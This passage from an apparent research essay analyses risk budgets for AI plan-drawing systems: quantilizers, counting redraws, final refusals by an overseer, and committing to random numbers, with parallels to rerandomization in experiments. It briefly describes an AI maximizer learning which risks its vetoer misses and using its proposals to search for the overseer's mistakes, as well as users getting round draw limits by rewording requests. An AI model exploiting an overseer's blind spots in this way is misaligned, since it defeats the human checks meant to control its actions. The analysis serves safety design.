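In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war in several ways. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. But the soldier may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, because each resident faces a risk of only 10%, even though a million innocent people are certain to die.

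A limit on each person's risk makes sense for harms that affect one user at a time, such as a wrong dose of medicine. For a harm that would affect everyone, it allows no more risk than the same limit on the total, because every draw exposes everyone and each person's risk equals the total risk.

Tarsney instead judges each choice separately and bases the verdict on the pair on those separate verdicts. The single bullet then makes no difference, because the sniper still makes two choices, one about each skier. Tarsney accepts the awkward result that the sniper is not allowed to shoot if the only possible shot kills both skiers.

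He also shows how hard it is to accept one small risk but reject many of them together. Suppose one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people may each do so, with different victims, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%. If so, one person may take all thousand risks, whether over a lifetime, at once, or by pressing a single button. A few more steps lead to the conclusion that someone may knowingly kill ten people to save 10,000. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, though each looks small.

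The early steps resemble a developer's move from one agent to a thousand copies. But the developer knows from the start that all the copies will run, and deploys them with a single decision. A limit on the total risk of the series suits that decision, whatever rule is right for someone who faces risky choices one at a time and can't foresee them.

Huemer's own solution is to give the forbidden act a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the probability. If harm is additive and each of two acts is worth its risk, then the two together are worth their combined risk, so the conflict disappears. Kosoy's penalty on the multiplier works in a similar way. But such penalties don't limit total risk, since an agent that finds twice as many worthwhile risks will take twice as much risk.

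### When does the allowance start again?

A limit that resets whenever past draws turn out harmless does not limit total risk in the long run. A 1% limit that resets every year allows a 50% chance of harm over 69 years. The reason to reset it is that the risk from, say, half a million harmless draws is gone, so it seems strange to count it against the next draw. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, includes the morality of sunk costs among the questions that repeated risky decisions raise.

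A developer who wants to keep total risk within 1% forever could allow half of that in the first year, a quarter in the second, and so on. With 500,000 uses a year and a base risk of one in a billion, the smallest permissible q would be 0.1 in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In the fifth year, even draws from γ would exceed the allowance. So a permanent limit isn't compatible with steady use unless the base risk keeps falling. A developer has to choose a period for the limit, and should state the total risk it allows over several periods.

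### Absolute constraints for AI systems

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to refuse certain acts whatever the benefits. One of the paper's arguments is that an AI that concludes it should kill millions of people is far more likely to be misaligned than right.

To handle risk, the agent rounds the expected seriousness of each act's violations to the nearest multiple of some unit, and compares benefits only between acts that tie after rounding. If the unit is 0.1 deaths, the risk of driving to a shop rounds to zero, so convenience can justify the trip. A one in a million chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, which doesn't round to zero. This is better than ignoring all tiny probabilities, which would allow that gamble.

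But rounding, like a threshold, lets small risks add up. If an agent performs 25 acts with 0.04 expected deaths each, every act rounds to zero, but the total is one expected death. Barrington acknowledges this problem in a footnote and suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risk, but gives no formula. A simple formula would be to permit only as much risk as remains from a fixed total, which is the same as the whole-series budget.

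A risk limit can also give an agent a reason not to check whether an action is dangerous. In another of Barrington's examples, Ronnie is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and exactly one chamber is loaded. If it is Chamber 1, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, firing will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, Ronnie ought to fire, because many lives may depend on it. But if he found out which chamber was loaded, he ought not to fire in either case, since he would be killing her for certain or scaring her for nothing. Barrington finds this acceptable for an absolutist, but it's a concern for a working system.

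### What counts as a redraw?

All of these limits require counting draws, which is hard. Software can count how often a user presses "regenerate", but the user can also reword the request, open a new session, ask a colleague to try or send the request to another copy of the agent. Each of these is a redraw if somebody then chooses among the results. If ten employees each draw one plan for the same project and their manager picks the best, the chosen plan is the best of 10 draws, even though each employee's log shows only one. If a thousand strangers each ask for an investment plan and everyone copies the one with the most impressive forecast, they are all using the best of 1,000 draws.

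Tarsney's view also depends on knowing where one choice ends and the next begins. He suggests counting the things that an agent can control separately, but admits that he hasn't worked out an answer and that the problem may be fatal to his proposal. The suggestion still helps here. Two wordings of a request for next year's budget are two draws for one decision because they lead to one budget, whereas requests for the budgets of two different companies are separate decisions.

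Software can't easily apply this test, because the text of a request doesn't show what the user will do with the answer. If the software matches only identical requests, a user can get around it by changing a word. But a doctor with two patients who have the same illness can get only one answer if the software treats all similar requests as one.

A developer can bound the total risk, however people group, compare or discard draws, by counting every draw that anybody could act on. If the system makes N draws in total, the chance that any of them is harmful is at most Nε/q, and nobody can carry out a harmful plan that the system never produced. But discarded draws count towards the total too. If users discard 19 plans out of 20, a million accepted plans require 20 million draws. With a base risk of one in a billion per draw, even draws straight from γ would then exceed a 1% limit.

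The base risk depends on the request, so a user who rewords it many times may be searching, perhaps unknowingly, for a wording that makes harmful plans common. A count of draws therefore gives a valid limit on total risk only if ε covers the worst wording anyone will try. Once a developer releases a model's weights publicly, nobody can count the draws.

### Refusing without drawing again

A simpler approach is to make each draw final. The agent draws one plan, and an overseer either approves it or refuses it. After a refusal, nothing happens. The probability that people carry out option a is then

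P(a)·s(a),

where s(a) is the chance that the overseer approves it. Since s(a) is at most 1, refusal never raises the probability of carrying out any given option, even if the overseer is a poor judge or actively prefers harmful plans. Redrawing after a refusal divides this probability by the acceptance rate α, and so loses the guarantee.

Doing nothing isn't always possible or safe. A hospital can't leave a patient untreated just because the overseer refused a treatment plan. The overseer could instead fall back on one draw directly from γ, which must also be final. This adds at most γ(a) to the probability of option a, so the multiplier is at most 1/q + 1, or 101 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

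A limited number of redraws falls between these cases. If the user may draw up to N times and accepts a fixed share α, the multiplier is at most

(1 − (1 − α)^N)/(q·α).

The table shows this for a 0.01-quantilizer and a user who accepts one plan in twenty.

| Rule | Largest multiplier | Chance of getting a plan the user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, then nothing | 100 | 5% |
| One draw, then an ordinary plan from γ | 101 | 5%, otherwise the ordinary plan |
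| Up to 3 draws, then nothing | 285 | 14% |
| Up to 20 draws, then nothing | 1,283 | 64% |
| Redraw until satisfied | 2,000 | practically 100% |

Except in the row with the fallback, the multiplier rises in exact proportion to the chance of satisfying the user, with each extra percentage point adding 20. No number of redraws improves this ratio, so the choice of how many to allow depends on how much it matters to get an acceptable plan. A user who accepts half of all plans loses much less from having only one draw.

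Refusal also loses its guarantee if the agent learns from it. Barrington describes a maximizer that can act only through a separate vetoer, which rejects unacceptable risks, and expects the maximizer to learn to place no value on acts the vetoer would reject. That seems plausible for risks the vetoer detects, but the maximizer could also learn which risks the vetoer misses. It would then be using its proposals to search for the vetoer's mistakes, and the formula for independent draws wouldn't apply.

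### Committing to the random numbers

Declaring a draw final works only if nobody can secretly repeat it. A computer uses a random number to make a random choice, so the developer can commit to that number before anyone knows which plan it will produce.

The random number must come after the user has submitted the request and the developer has fixed the model, the scoring rule and q. It comes from a source that neither of them controls, such as a public lottery held at an agreed time. The software uses the number to draw the plan, and an auditor with the same inputs can later repeat the calculation to confirm that the number produced that plan.

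Revealing the random number before the wording is fixed defeats the purpose, because a user who knows the number can privately try a hundred wordings and submit the one that leads to the most attractive plan, which is best-of-100. The developer could also keep the number secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it beforehand, which makes it practically impossible to swap the number later. But a developer who knows the number can run the same private search.

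To keep copies that receive the same request from sharing a draw, the software can combine the number with each copy's serial number.

Commitment leaves a record of each request, so an auditor can count the ones that concern the same decision, but it doesn't stop a user from submitting a new request tomorrow. It also delays each answer, requires software that reproduces its results exactly, and removes the second chance a user would otherwise have when a plan is bad for an innocent reason, such as a misunderstood request.

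### Rerandomization in experiments

Scientists who run randomized experiments have also dealt with the temptation to redraw. They assign people at random to a treatment or control group, and sometimes want to draw again because the groups are visibly unequal. With ten independent characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, there is a 40% chance that at least one will differ "significantly" between the groups at the usual 5% level.

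Morgan and Rubin (2012), in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments*, argue that experimenters may redraw a random assignment as long as they decide beforehand what counts as acceptable balance. Rubin tells a story in which Ronald Fisher, a founder of the randomized experiment, said he would redraw a badly unbalanced assignment if the experiment had not started.

In their procedure, researchers record everyone's characteristics, write down a standard of balance, and draw assignments until one meets it. They usually measure balance by the Mahalanobis distance, which summarizes the gap between the two groups' averages in a single number, taking into account how the characteristics vary together. Every acceptable assignment is then equally likely, so the procedure is a random satisficer with a multiplier of 1/α. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (Ribeiro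 Junior and Branson, 2025) gives 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as common choices of α.

Morgan and Rubin derive a formula for the gain in precision when the groups are the same size, the averages follow bell curves, and the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The calculation here applies that formula to ten characteristics that together explain half of the variation in the outcome.

| Acceptance rate | Multiplier | Fall in variance of the gap between groups | Fall in variance of the estimated effect | Average draws for 1,000 acceptable assignments |
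|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 62% | 31% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 79% | 40% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88% | 44% | 1,000,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in the multiplier.

The last column matters because the analysis has to follow the same rule as the draw. To find out whether a result could be due to chance, researchers simulate many assignments and keep only those that meet the original standard. If they use the ordinary formulas instead, they overestimate their uncertainty. Ignoring redraws is more dangerous for AI risk because it leads auditors to underestimate how large the risk could be. An auditor who treats a plan accepted under a one-in-twenty standard as a single unrestricted draw underestimates the largest possible multiplier by a factor of 20.

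Researchers can loosen the standard after each failed draw, provided they fix the schedule in advance. The standard must also treat the two groups symmetrically, and even then it can produce misleading estimates when the groups differ in size. In Morgan and Rubin's three-person example, only one assignment meets the standard, and it yields an estimated effect of 1/2 when the true average effect is 1/3. Such a design is no longer random, and Ribeiro Junior and Branson note that having only one acceptable assignment makes the usual randomization-based analysis impossible.

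In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) study the version in which researchers draw K assignments and keep the best balanced. They assess how well the most sceptical audience would expect the experiment to guide policy. With N participants, the expected success rate of the chosen policy is at most 2√(ln K/N) below the best possible. For 1,000 participants, that is 14 percentage points at K = 100 and 19 at K = 10,000. Like the multiplier of n for best-of-n, this limit holds however the researchers choose among the K assignments, even if they let funders or local communities pick.

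As a rule of thumb, they suggest drawing no more assignments than there are participants, up to a maximum of 100. They also prefer a standard such as "the best 5% of assignments" to a fixed level of balance, because researchers may not realise how few assignments reach a fixed level. A quantilizer has the same advantage over a random satisficer. Their advice depends on researchers counting their draws honestly, and they cite earlier work showing that many redraw without reporting it.

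In experiments, extra draws weaken the protection of randomization slowly because badly misleading assignments become exponentially rarer as the number of participants rises. Researchers would need something like 2^N draws to lose that protection entirely. Nothing similar makes harmful plans rarer, so their risk can grow in proportion to the number of draws. Experimenters also know their base distribution exactly, whereas a developer has to estimate γ.

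Developers can still copy the practice of writing the rule down before drawing. Suppose a 0.01-quantilizer must draw up to 20 plans, take the first that meets a stated standard, and carry out one draw from γ if none does. This multiplies the base risk by at most 2,001, whatever the acceptance rate. With a base risk of one in a billion and a 1% limit on total risk, the developer can permit about 5,000 such decisions, compared with 100,000 if every first draw is final.
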